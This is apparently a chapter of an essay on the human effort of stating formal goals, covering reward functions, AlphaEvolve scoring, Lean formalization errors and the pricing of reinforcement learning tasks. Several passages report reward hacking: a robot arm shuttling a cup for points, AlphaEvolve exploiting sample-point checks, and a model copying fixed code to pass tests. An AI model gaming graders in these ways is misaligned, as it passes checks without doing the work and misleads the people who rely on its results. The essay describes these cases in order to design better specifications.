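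### Design objectives and reward functions

An engineer who uses optimization software states a goal as a quantity to minimize and a set of limits. This can take minutes when the vocabulary exists. Suppose someone wants the lightest steel bar that sticks out 30 cm from a wall and bends no more than 1 mm under a load of 500 newtons (about 50 kg) at its tip. For a bar of width w and height h, the standard formula for bending gives

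w × h³ ≥ 270,000 mm⁴

and the weight is proportional to w × h. At the limit, w × h equals 270,000/h², so doubling the height cuts the weight by three quarters. A bar 20 mm tall has to be about 34 mm wide. One that is 40 mm tall needs a width of only 4.2 mm, and at 80 mm the width falls to about half a millimeter. The software will keep going for as long as it is allowed to, and return a strip of metal foil standing on edge.

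The strip meets both conditions as written but is useless, because it would buckle sideways under a load of roughly 11 newtons. The engineer adds a limit on buckling and runs the software again. That limit could have been derived from physics if the goal had been stated as "holds the load", but physics doesn't determine what height would look acceptable above a kitchen counter or how sharp an edge the household will tolerate. In the accounting model, S is a few minutes here and K is the number of rounds it takes to notice what is missing. For a single bracket, there may be no later uses over which to spread that effort.

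Writing reward functions for robots takes the same kind of work, with a training run between attempts. Few researchers have published how many hours this takes. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2017 that they had spent two hours writing a reward function for a simulated robot's backflip. The robot learned to flip, though not elegantly.

A short reward can favor the wrong behavior. Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup to a shelf 50 cm away and earns one point for every centimeter it moves the cup closer. Delivering the cup earns 50 points. Moving it 10 cm forward and 10 cm back earns 10 points per round trip, so after six trips the arm has 60 points and the cup is where it started. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task.

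The engineer can fix this by subtracting a point for every centimeter the cup moves away from the shelf. The total then depends only on where the cup starts and finishes, so moving it back and forth earns nothing. To discover that this penalty is needed, the engineer has to watch the robot or think carefully about the arithmetic, and then has to add the penalty, retrain the robot and watch it again. With or without the penalty, the arm earns the full 50 points even if the cup is empty when it reaches the shelf.

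## Formalizing research tasks: scoring functions, theorem statements and libraries

The designer of a robot arm has to work out what counts as success before anyone can score the arm. Mathematicians can usually skip this step, because other mathematicians have already defined exactly what would count as an answer. Putting that definition into a form a machine can check still takes anywhere from an afternoon to several years, depending mainly on whether someone has already formalized the concepts it uses.

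### A few hours per problem

The best evidence for the low end comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical objects by writing programs. The user supplies a scoring function. A language model writes variations on some of the better programs found so far, the scoring function runs and rates each one, and those that score well go into the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most and beat it on several.

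Preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve usually took the four authors up to a few hours. That is a rough average, and the conditions were favorable because one author was Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, and most of the problems came down to bounding some number. Often only half of such a problem suited AlphaEvolve. If the question is how small a certain set can be, it can produce a small one, but it can't show that no smaller one exists.

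### From a question to a score

One of the 67 problems is to find the smallest Nikodym set in a square grid of points with q rows and q columns, where q is a prime number. Straight lines that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the opposite side. A set of grid points is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid, whether or not it is in the set, lies on a line whose other points are all in the set.

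On a 3-by-3 grid with rows and columns numbered 0, 1 and 2, row 0 and column 0 together contain five points. Each of the five is on a line that lies entirely in this set, either row 0 or column 0. The point (1, 1) is not in the set, but it is on a line with (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are. The point (2, 2) is on a line with (0, 1) and (1, 0) that wraps around the edge, and the remaining two points have similar lines. So five points are enough, and a short check by hand shows that four are not.

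A scoring function only has to repeat this check. It takes a candidate program's set of points, goes through the q + 1 lines at each point of the grid, and rejects the set if any point has no suitable line. A set that passes is scored by its size relative to the grid, with smaller being better. For q = 47 the check takes at most 4.9 million lookups, which a computer can do quickly. Georgiev and colleagues wanted a method that works for every q, so they scored each program on many large values of q and averaged the results. In the accounting model, V is close to zero because the check needs little beyond lists and arithmetic, and S is a short piece of code.

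K, the time spent on validation, is harder to keep small. A scoring function that left out the line check would give the best score to the empty set. Georgiev and colleagues describe a subtler "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited scoring functions that tested a condition only at sample points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the scoring function evaluates it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it equals zero at all of those points, but it is negative everywhere in between. Sampling ten times as finely doesn't help, because a function that oscillates ten times as fast will still pass. The user needs a test that covers the gaps, for instance by limiting how quickly the function may change.

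A scoring function can also be correct but give the search too little guidance. One of the problems asks how many cylinders can all touch one another. Counting the touching cylinders would have matched the goal, but the count doesn't distinguish an arrangement that nearly works from one that is far off. A score based on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful. Designing such a score is extra work for the user, separate from stating the goal.

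Advice also made a large difference. In one experiment on Nikodym sets, q was the square of a prime. Earlier mathematicians had shown that the smallest sets leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve only found sets that leave out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then reran the experiment and told the system that the better figure was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a small fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and it eventually reached the full figure. For q = 10,201, the square of 101, and ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 points and q^(3/2) is about a million, out of 104 million in the grid.

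That hint was only one sentence, but writing it required knowing the answer, which nobody would know for an open problem. Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its users were experts in the problem. An operator should therefore price the few hours at an expert's wage.

These hours measure the labor of stating a formal goal, which is only part of the work of using a system without human models. A language model trained on human writing generates AlphaEvolve's programs, and it can act on advice in plain English. On a problem about autocorrelation, roughly how much a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself, the researchers mentioned a Newton-type optimization method from an earlier paper. AlphaEvolve then lowered the best known upper bound on a constant from 1.50992 to 1.5032. A system without human models could use the same scoring function,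 but someone would have to turn the advice into code or a number. Nobody knows how far the search would get without the advice.

### The definitions beneath a theorem

Scoring a recipe on many values of q doesn't show that it works for every q, so Georgiev and colleagues also needed proofs. One case was Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction and are closely related to Nikodym sets. In three dimensions, a second AI system wrote a proof about one of AlphaEvolve's constructions, and a third translated it into Lean. The translation was possible only because Mathlib already contained everything the proof used. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for the third system, so the researchers checked it by hand.

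In Lean, every concept in a claim needs a formal definition, which usually depends on other definitions. Min and colleagues describe these dependencies as a tower, using the Pythagorean theorem as an example. Layer 0 introduces basic objects such as points, basic relations such as being on the same side of a line, and axioms about them. Layer 1 uses these to define compound notions such as angles and triangles. Layer 2 holds notation, lemmas and tactics, which are small programs that automate routine proof steps. Layer 3 contains the theorem. Stating the theorem requires only layers 0 and 1 and perhaps the notation, but in practice people also need the lemmas to check that a definition behaves as it should.

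Min and colleagues include ISA-Formal in their list of long projects and also give durations for three famous efforts in mathematics. This table gives those durations and adds a last column showing what each statement depends on.

| Project | Started | Duration | What the statement needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kepler conjecture | 2003 | 11 years | Balls, volume and a limit |
| Odd order theorem | 2006 | 6 years | Finite groups, and what makes a group solvable |
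| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 2020 | 1.5 years | Substantial parts of condensed mathematics, a recent field |

Like the ISA-Formal figure, these are calendar years, so they don't measure the labor of stating a goal. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), Thomas Hales announced the project in January 2003, but major work on formalizing the written part of the proof started only in 2008, when funding arrived. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem that moved forward when software engineers volunteered a few hours at the weekend. The end date is also a matter of choice. Spektrum reports that the mathematician Peter Scholze, whose theorem the Liquid Tensor Experiment was meant to check, learned after half a year that his proof was correct.

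The durations also include the proofs. The Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, takes only a few lines to state once a library has a definition of volume, so most of the 11 years must have gone into the proof. The odd order theorem, that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, uses concepts that undergraduates learn. The Liquid Tensor Experiment is the only one of the three projects for which Min and colleagues report that the team had to build a good part of a field before it could state its target. Its statement therefore probably took the most labor, although the project was the shortest.

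Proofs have come to take far less labor since then. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026. The proof has 13 million lines, though stating the theorem requires only whole numbers, addition and powers.

Statements alone accumulate quickly. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of research problems in Lean that Google DeepMind started. The collection has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Contributors had to write 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked, and they have corrected 291 misformalizations. Over half of the statements are in number theory and combinatorics.

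Once a statement is in the collection, anyone can use it. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. For the Lean version, OpenAI took the statement from the collection and changed only things like imports and notation. OpenAI's own V and S for that goal were close to zero.

### The Riemann hypothesis in one line

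Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* reproduces, fits on a single line. Read from left to right, its parts are:

| Lean | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `∀ (s : ℂ),` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0 →` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `(¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or a later number in that series, |
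| `s ≠ 1 →` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

The third row uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The condition s ≠ 1 closes a gap that outside experts noticed in the first version. Loeffler and Stoll explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that the gap was harmless because Mathlib's placeholder value at 1 is about −0.98, not zero, though they needed a long and delicate calculation to find this out.

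Nearly all the difficulty is in `riemannZeta`. Textbooks usually start from the sum

1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which settles on a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1. The zeros that the hypothesis is about have real parts between 0 and 1, where the sum diverges. Mathematicians deal with this by analytic continuation. There is exactly one way to extend the function to the rest of the complex plane, apart from s = 1, that keeps it differentiable everywhere. A Lean definition has to construct this extension explicitly, and Mathlib's does so in three steps:

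1. Λ₀(s) = ∫₁^∞ (t^(s/2) + t^((1−s)/2)) × (θ(it) − 1)/2 × dt/t
2. Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)
3. ζ(s) = π^(s/2) × Λ(s) / Γ(s/2), with a correction at s = 0

Here θ(it) is the sum of e^(−πn²t) over all integers n, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to complex numbers. The integral is finite for every s because θ(it) − 1 shrinks extremely fast as t grows. The placeholder arises in step 2, where Lean evaluates 1/(1 − 1) as 0.

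These formulas look nothing like the sum that textbooks start from, so the library also contains a proof that the two agree wherever the sum converges. Without that proof, a reader would have little reason to believe that the one-line statement is about the zeta function, so writing the proof is part of the work of stating the goal.

The definition and properties of θ take about 900 lines of Lean. The extension and its main symmetry, worked out for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions, take another 3,300. These counts exclude the underlying Fourier analysis. They are also higher than the hypothesis requires, because Loeffler and Stoll proved several steps more generally than necessary so that others could build on them. Alpöge's proof is about 4,000 times as long as the two parts together.

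Others have built on this work. *AI and Number Theory* (Shi, 2026) collects open problems from a May 2026 workshop hosted by the American Institute of Mathematics, which has a Lean file that states many of them. At least seven of those statements, including the claim that ζ(5) is irrational, use Mathlib's zeta function, and most take only a line or two. Amazon Web Services used a formula for θ from the same project in verified software for privacy-preserving computation, a use that Loeffler and Stoll had not expected.

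Where Mathlib lacked a definition, the institute's file sometimes includes one. One problem states that no function in the Selberg class, a family of functions that share the zeta function's main properties, has a degree strictly between 2 and 3. The theorem takes one line, but stating it required first defining the class, and that definition has 19 components.

A missing definition can also stop people from stating a goal. The extended Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about Dedekind zeta functions, which play the role of the zeta function in larger number systems. As of May 2026, Google DeepMind had deliberately left it out of its collection because Mathlib defined these functions only by their sum. Where the sum diverges, Lean gives it the placeholder value 0, so a point such as s = 0.3 would count as a zero off the line and make the statement false. A number theorist can state the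 extended hypothesis on paper in a sentence, but to state it properly in Lean, someone first has to extend these functions beyond the region where the sum converges, as Loeffler and Stoll did for the Riemann zeta function.

### Goals nobody has stated formally

Of the first 58 problems in the American Institute of Mathematics file, 28 have a formal statement and 30 are marked "not formalized" with no reason given. Some of the 30 probably just need someone to write the statement. One, for example, concerns the Mahler measure of polynomials, which another entry in the file already uses. But others are requests that no library could make precise, such as generalizing known methods for counting points on certain geometric objects, or finding places where the zeta function is likely to be large. Shi also lists a request for a new conjecture about the function's average size. Number theorists would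 probably recognize a good answer to any of these, but the requests don't include a test that a machine could apply.

The same goes for a promising experiment. One natural proxy is expected information gain, which Kobalczyk and colleagues used to score clarifying questions. Suppose one experiment would decide between two equally likely theories of a disease, and another would show which of 1,024 equally likely factories made a batch of test tubes. The disease experiment yields 1 bit and the test-tube experiment yields 10, so a system that maximizes the proxy will choose the test-tube experiment. An operator could correct this by weighting each question by its importance, but choosing those weights is most of the difficulty of picking an experiment.

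Good explanations are even harder to specify formally. Any valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would satisfy the statement in Mathlib, and the one that was found does, but mathematicians still want more from it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of the proof's arguments and that researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations that specialists can follow. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics."

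Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it is clear, so an operator could add a proxy for clarity, such as a reward for shorter proofs. Length is easy to measure, but the shortest proof may be the least instructive, because a single call to a powerful tactic can replace fifty lines that would have shown a reader why something is true. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) ends by calling for formal proofs that "humans and machines can read equally well."

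Some proxies help when researchers want constructions they can learn from. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for one program that handles many sizes, and in some experiments they showed it earlier solutions only for small cases. This seemed to encourage simpler and more general ideas. But its first good Nikodym construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyze. The researchers simplified it by hand and got a smaller set than any previously known, which Tao is writing up in a separate paper. AlphaEvolve's score depended only on size, so a construction's usefulness as a starting point for a person did not affect it.

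Scoring explanations faithfully requires predicting what human readers will understand, and a system that can do that contains a human model. The operator could instead ask readers to grade the explanations, but then the system would be optimizing for human approval, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. The remaining option is to ask the system only for the proof and pay people to work out the explanation afterward. That labor counts toward u, the human work at each use, and for a proof of 17 million lines it could easily exceed the labor of writing the statement.

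## Checking that a formal goal says what was meant

Even a one-line goal can be the wrong goal. In the accounting model, K is the time an operator spends looking for and correcting such mistakes. Lahiri points out that only the user can ultimately judge a specification. Software can still help by picking out the cases the user most needs to check.

### Too strict or too loose

Lahiri calls a specification sound if it never rejects a correct result, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. Researchers can estimate both properties before anyone has written the program, using examples that pair an input with an output the user considers correct. A specification is sound on those examples if it accepts all of them. To estimate completeness, software alters the correct outputs and measures the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

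Lahiri's example is a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a two-line specification for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The first line is

`ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))`

so anything in the result must be in both lists. The second line forbids repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled this specification "strong", but the arrow in the first line points only one way. Nothing requires an element that is in both lists to appear in the result, so the empty list always passes. Replacing `==>` with the two-way arrow `<==>` closes the gap. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the two versions treat possible outputs as follows.

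| Output | One-way arrow | Two-way arrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [2, 3] | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects, since 4 is only in one list | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects, since 2 appears twice | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects, since 3 is missing |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 2] | Accepts | Accepts |

Both versions accept the correct answer, [2, 3], so both are sound on this example. Of the four clearly wrong outputs, the one-way version rejects two and the two-way version rejects all four, for completeness scores of 50% and 100%. These scores leave out [3, 2], which is wrong only if the user cares about order. Counting it as wrong lowers the scores to 40% and 80%, so someone has to decide what counts as a mistake before the measurement can be automatic.

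The method is still useful because it can catch errors that people overlook. In the full evaluation Lahiri describes, software found three mislabeled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labelers had missed.

A specification that is too strict is usually less dangerous for an operator than one that is too loose. When it is too strict, the system fails or reports that the task is impossible, and someone investigates. The system succeeds under a loose specification, so the operator has no particular reason to look again. Time lost to an overly strict specification counts toward K, while an overly loose one raises pF, the chance of a miss that nobody notices.

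### Why software can't just compare two versions

A trusted formal version to compare against would make a draft easier for the operator to check, but whoever wrote that version would face the same problem. The comparison is also hard, as Min and colleagues explain. Lean can recognize two statements as the same if unfolding their definitions turns one into the other, but unfolding doesn't turn m + 0 into 0 + m. A looser test would count two statements as equivalent whenever software can prove that each implies the other. Any two theorems pass that test, so 1 + 1 = 2 would be equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem.

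As a compromise, a checker called BEq+ allows only a few routine proof steps. Its reported matches are correct 98.0% of the time, but it recognizes only 48.3% of the pairs that match. An operator who relied on it would still have to read more than half of the correct statements, along with the incorrect ones. BEq+ can also accept n × 1 = n as a version of n + 0 = n, because routine steps prove both.

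### Two mathematicians for every exercise

In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) translated 430 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook into Lean, without the solutions. Software transcribed the scanned pages, and language models could supply first drafts of the Lean statements. For each exercise, a contributor then wrote a self-contained English version and made sure the Lean matched it, and a second mathematician reviewed the pair. The people who did this writing and checking had PhDs or were advanced graduate students. They found it the most laborious stage of the project, but they don't report how many hours it took.

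Lee and colleagues also ran several AI systems on all 1,966 exercises in the book. OpenAI's GPT-5, asked once per exercise, produced at least one statement that compiled for 44.1% of them. Codex, a coding agent built on GPT-5 that could read Lean's error messages and try again, reached 95.5%. A different model, Claude Opus 4.7, then judged whether each file matched its exercise's meaning, and rated 45.1% of GPT-5's files and 51.2% of Codex's as faithful. Compiler feedback helped much more with compiling than with meaning, which a compiler can't check.

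The 51.2% is a rough figure. Nobody calibrated the judge against experts, and Lee and colleagues use its scores only to compare models. The figure also counts files rather than exercises, including files that didn't compile. The judge rated another 38.4% of the agent's files as partly faithful, and the faults it reported most often were missing conditions and conclusions that were too weak. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models would probably do better.

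People also made mistakes on this material. One exercise concerns the inverse of a product in a group, where the order of multiplication can matter. The inverse of a₁a₂…aₙ is the product of the inverses in reverse order, just as shoes put on after socks have to come off first. A hand-written Lean version left the inverses in the original order, and Claude caught the error.

In another case the error was in the textbook. An exercise stated for every positive whole number n included the term p^(n−2), which isn't a whole number when n = 1. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 1 − 2 as 0, and the statement compiled. The theorem prover Aristotle found a counterexample with n = 1 and p = 3, and the project added the condition n ≥ 2.

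Some exercises ask for an answer as well as a proof. One asks for the order of every element in arithmetic modulo 12. An element's order is the smallest number of copies of it that add up to 0, so the order of 2 is 6. Lee and colleagues left blanks for the answers in the Lean statement, but a system could fill each blank with the expression "the order of this element" and prove it correct in one step, so they wrote a separate script to reject such answers. The formal goal of the exercise therefore consists of the theorem and the script, and someone has to validate both.

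### Where the errors come from

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 misformalizations, which are formal statements that compiled but didn't express the intended problem. The project sorts them by type.

| Type | Fixed | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation | 140 | The Lean omits a condition that is in the source, or has "for all" where the source has "there exists" |
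| Semantic | 103 | A definition or operation behaves differently in Lean from what the writer expected |
| Implicit conventions | 23 | The source leaves readers to assume "for all sufficiently large n" |
| Reporting | 15 | The problem changed as later authors repeated it |
| Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced parenthesis changes the meaning |
| Mathematical | 1 | The source itself contains a mathematical error |

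A semantic error can be very small. One definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. A polynomial has coefficient 0 for all powers above its degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any theorem about all polynomials meeting it would have been trivially true because there were none.

In 252 of the 291 cases (87%), the source was accurate and explicit, and the mistake was in the translation. A careful reader could have found it by comparing the text with the Lean. The other 39 cases required working out what a mathematician had meant but either left out or wrote incorrectly.

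One such problem came from Paul Erdős, who posed many of the questions in the collection. Problem 978 in the online catalog of his questions asked about a polynomial f of degree k. Are there infinitely many whole numbers n for which no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides f(n)? Consider

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8

which has degree 5, so the relevant power is 3. A product of five consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 8, so f(n) is always divisible by 8, or 2³. The answer for this polynomial is no, for a reason that has nothing to do with the difficulty of the problem. After several attempts to formalize the question, the catalog added conditions. One of them is that for every prime p, there must be some n for which p^(k−2) doesn't divide f(n), which excludes the polynomial above.

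Another Erdős problem, number 741, has several sensible readings with different answers. It uses the word "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets, that share never settles on one value as one counts higher, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that an AI agent disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, and that it remains open for lower density. All three are legitimate formal statements, and only someone who knows the question's purpose can choose among them.

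Adamczewski and Bloom were building a test of AI systems from 68 conjectures by Erdős and others, and took 50 of the formal statements from *Formal Conjectures*. Software formalized the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the online catalog, checked each one. Where a problem was ambiguous, they chose the reading that best fitted its spirit. Few operators will have someone as well qualified to check that a formal goal says what was meant.

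### Errors that get past people

In an audit of 100 *Formal Conjectures* statements, drawn at random from everything except the open problems, at least 14 were unfaithful, although the project requires a human expert in both Lean and the subject to review every contribution. Seven of the 14 differed slightly from the source but were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The audit is more informative than the project's 291 corrections, which don't show how many mistakes remain. The corrections also don't give an error rate, because *Formal Conjectures* reported the same number in May 2026, when it had 2,615 statements, and later, when it had 7,559.

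Only those three would raise pF, because a system could prove them and appear to have finished the job. The sample included many simple test statements, so the rate for difficult goals could well be higher.

Min and colleagues give error counts for two older collections. In ProofNet, a set of 371 statements in undergraduate mathematics, researchers corrected 118, or 31.8%. In PutnamBench, which has 672 Lean statements from a university mathematics competition, contributors had found and fixed at least 58, or 8.6%. People wrote the faulty statements in both collections. The two rates differ partly because people have not searched both collections equally hard for errors.

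People can also misjudge statements they didn't write, so reading a statement and finding nothing wrong is weak evidence that it is right. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports human verdicts on whether each of 3,752 machine-written statements matched its source. It counts 1,142 of them, or 30%, as equivalent. *SemantEq* (2026) reviewed some of those verdicts and changed 102 from equivalent to not equivalent. It used a slightly different standard and mostly looked at cases its software had already flagged, so this isn't a measure of how often reviewers err.

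### Using a prover to find mistakes

A better test is to try both to prove and to disprove the statement. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly attempts both across *Formal Conjectures*, and the people who inspect its results mostly find misformalizations. A disproof of an easy special case suggests that a definition is wrong. A very short proof of a famous open problem is also suspicious.

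The agents in *Maestro* (2026) disproved 22 statements in published benchmarks, most of them false because of errors in the formalization. One, from PutnamBench, concerns a function f given by an infinite sum of powers of x with coefficients 0 or 1. The task is to show that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The formal version has `f 1/2`, which in Lean means f(1)/2, instead of `f (1/2)`. The sum diverges at 1, and Lean assigns a divergent sum the value 0, so f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational.

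The same thing happens in software. According to *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write verified programs, faulty specifications can pass both compilation and human review, then be found when an agent attempts a proof. *Vero* therefore lets an agent submit a proof that the specification is faulty, for example because no program could meet some requirement, or because some requirements can be met individually but not together. The seL4 team also had to keep revising its specifications as its proofs progressed.

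If nobody investigates, a failure caused by a faulty goal can be mistaken for a weakness in the system. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, selected 20 benchmark statements with proven defects and gave them to two AI provers, which solved none. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

Statements that are too weak have the opposite effect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite Erdős problem 124, which Aristotle solved in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. *Formal Conjectures* mentions a different flaw in the same problem, an unintended extra assumption, and adds that the proof didn't depend on it. People looked closely because an AI system had apparently solved an open problem. A routine engineering task might get less attention.

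This kind of help is attractive to an operator who wants to avoid human models, because a prover can find a counterexample without knowing anything about people. A human-model-free system could therefore report that its own goal is false, contradictory or trivial, which would save the operator some of K without the system having to guess what the operator wanted. But it couldn't report that a goal is sensible but different from the one intended. For example, a proof of the upper-density version of problem 741 wouldn't show that the person asking cared about lower density.

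Language models can look for that kind of mismatch by comparing the formal statement with the original text, though this reintroduces models of humans. They also raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, many with known errors, asking it to check each for six kinds of error. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person would have to read about four warnings to find one real error.

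### What AI companies pay for a checked task

These projects provide no figures for the hourly cost of validation or the hours needed per statement. The prices that companies training AI models pay for reinforcement learning tasks give a rough estimate of the cost. Each task has a prompt and a grader, a scoring function used in training. The grader might run tests on a program or compare a spreadsheet with a reference solution.

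In 2026, Barber and Denain published a survey of this market with the research organization Epoch AI, based on input from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. At an assumed labor cost of $100 an hour, the usual range pays for 2 to 20 hours of work, and $20,000 pays for 200 hours, or five full-time weeks. If experts cost $200 an hour, the hours halve.

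Many of those hours are spent on validation. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good task, and one founder said checking for it takes "many many iterations." In a bug-fixing task, for example, the model might copy the corrected code from a later version stored in the same project, and the grader would accept it because the tests pass. Training with such a grader can teach the model to cheat.

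But the price covers more than specification. It also covers the supplier's profit and the work of managing contractors and adjusting the difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. An operator who only wants the work done wouldn't need that adjustment. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. The simulated software in which a task takes place can cost extra, from about $20,000 for a copy of a website to around $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. Hundreds of tasks may share one simulation, much as many theorems share a library.

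In other ways, the price may understate the full cost of a formal goal. A supplier can sell the same task to several companies, so what one buyer pays may not cover all the labor. Some graders are language models that score an answer against a written rubric. These graders aren't formal specifications in the sense used here, and a system designed to avoid human models couldn't use them without bringing human models back in. The figures are best taken as order-of-magnitude estimates for a contained task in a setting that someone has already built.

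The buyers can justify the expense because they use each task many times. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much computing power a company would soon spend on one task. They assumed that each attempt would produce 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models write), priced at $15 per million, with 64 attempts in a training run and five runs:

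500,000 × $15/1,000,000 × 64 × 5 = $2,400

Erdil and colleagues projected the token count one year ahead. With the 100,000 tokens they considered typical in August 2025, the total is $480. They argued that it makes little sense to save money on a task and then waste expensive computing power on it, and they predicted that leading companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Their company builds such tasks, so it stood to gain if buyers agreed. A few months later, Barber and Denain reported prices that were mostly still below that level.

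On the same assumptions, a model attempts each task 320 times. If a task takes $2,000 of human labor to create, that labor costs $6.25 per attempt, slightly less than the $7.50 spent on computing power. At $100 an hour, the $2,000 pays for 20 hours of work, or just under four minutes per attempt. A company that wanted the task done only once would need a single result to justify all 20 hours.

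## How assistants infer intent, and what their users still pay

An operator who wants a task done once can describe it to an assistant in a sentence because other people have already supplied most of the information that sentence leaves out. Many did so without meaning to, by writing text that later went into a training set. AI companies paid others to compare a model's answers and choose the better one. The operator has often supplied more in files that the assistant can open. The operator can add whatever is still missing by answering the assistant's questions, and only these answers take more of the operator's time once the task is assigned.

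### Where the missing information comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. Doing this well requires some knowledge of what people mean. Suppose someone on a web forum asks how to remove the duplicates from a list of songs, another user posts code that also shuffles the songs, and the first user complains that the playlist is ruined. A model that can predict such complaints has learned that people expect a list to keep its order, the detail that Lahiri's two-line postcondition left out.

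Human text can also stand in for a definition that nobody knows how to write. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, researchers took models trained on internet text and trained them further to predict the "TL;DR" summaries that people had written for online posts. A formal specification of a good summary would have to define which details of a post matter to a reader. The researchers didn't need one because people had already decided which details mattered in each post when they wrote the summaries for their own purposes.

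Imitation has limits because people write bad summaries as well as good ones. The OpenAI team therefore showed people two summaries of the same post and asked them to pick the better one. The team used these choices to train a reward model, which predicts the summary a person would choose, and then adjusted the summarizer with reinforcement learning until its summaries scored well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already combined the two kinds of training, with a constraint that keeps the adjusted model from drifting too far from the original. Without such a constraint, the model can start producing strange text of a kind no person has judged, for which the reward model's predictions are unreliable.

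A reward model closely resembles Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model, a learned predictor of whether people would say yes or no. Preference training saves the operator labor by building the kind of component that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to leave out.

A model learns about people in general from text and comparisons, but it has to learn about a particular operator from that operator's files and earlier messages. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the code editor Cursor, whose agent can search and edit files, run commands and ask the user for more details. If a developer types "add a test for the date parser", the existing tests show which testing library the project uses, where test files belong and how the team names them. A system without human models could use some of this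 too, since the choice of testing library is a fact about the project. But a project's files usually contain old habits alongside current ones, and choosing which to follow requires guessing what the developer wants to keep.

Users may still have to answer the assistant's questions. In the earlier example with 1,024 readings, an assistant that asked needed about two questions on average, and one that never asked was wrong one time in ten. Suppose each question takes the user a minute, and redoing the work after a wrong guess takes half an hour. Asking then takes 2 minutes per task and guessing takes an average of 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If the work takes only 15 minutes to redo, guessing takes an average of 1.5 minutes, so the assistant should guess. This assumes that the user notices every wrong guess. An unnoticed one incurs L, which can justify asking many questions.

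Some companies now train models to identify missing information before acting on unclear instructions. Google says its coding model Gemini 4 Carbon does this, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing security flaws* (2026). Google also reports a 26% reduction in actions beyond the scope of the task and a 29% reduction in "under-service", which presumably means doing less than the user asked. Both figures are relative. A 26% reduction could mean that the model oversteps on 7.4% of tasks instead of 10%, or on 0.74% instead of 1%, and an operator needs the actual rate to estimate pA.

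### A backflip from 900 comparisons

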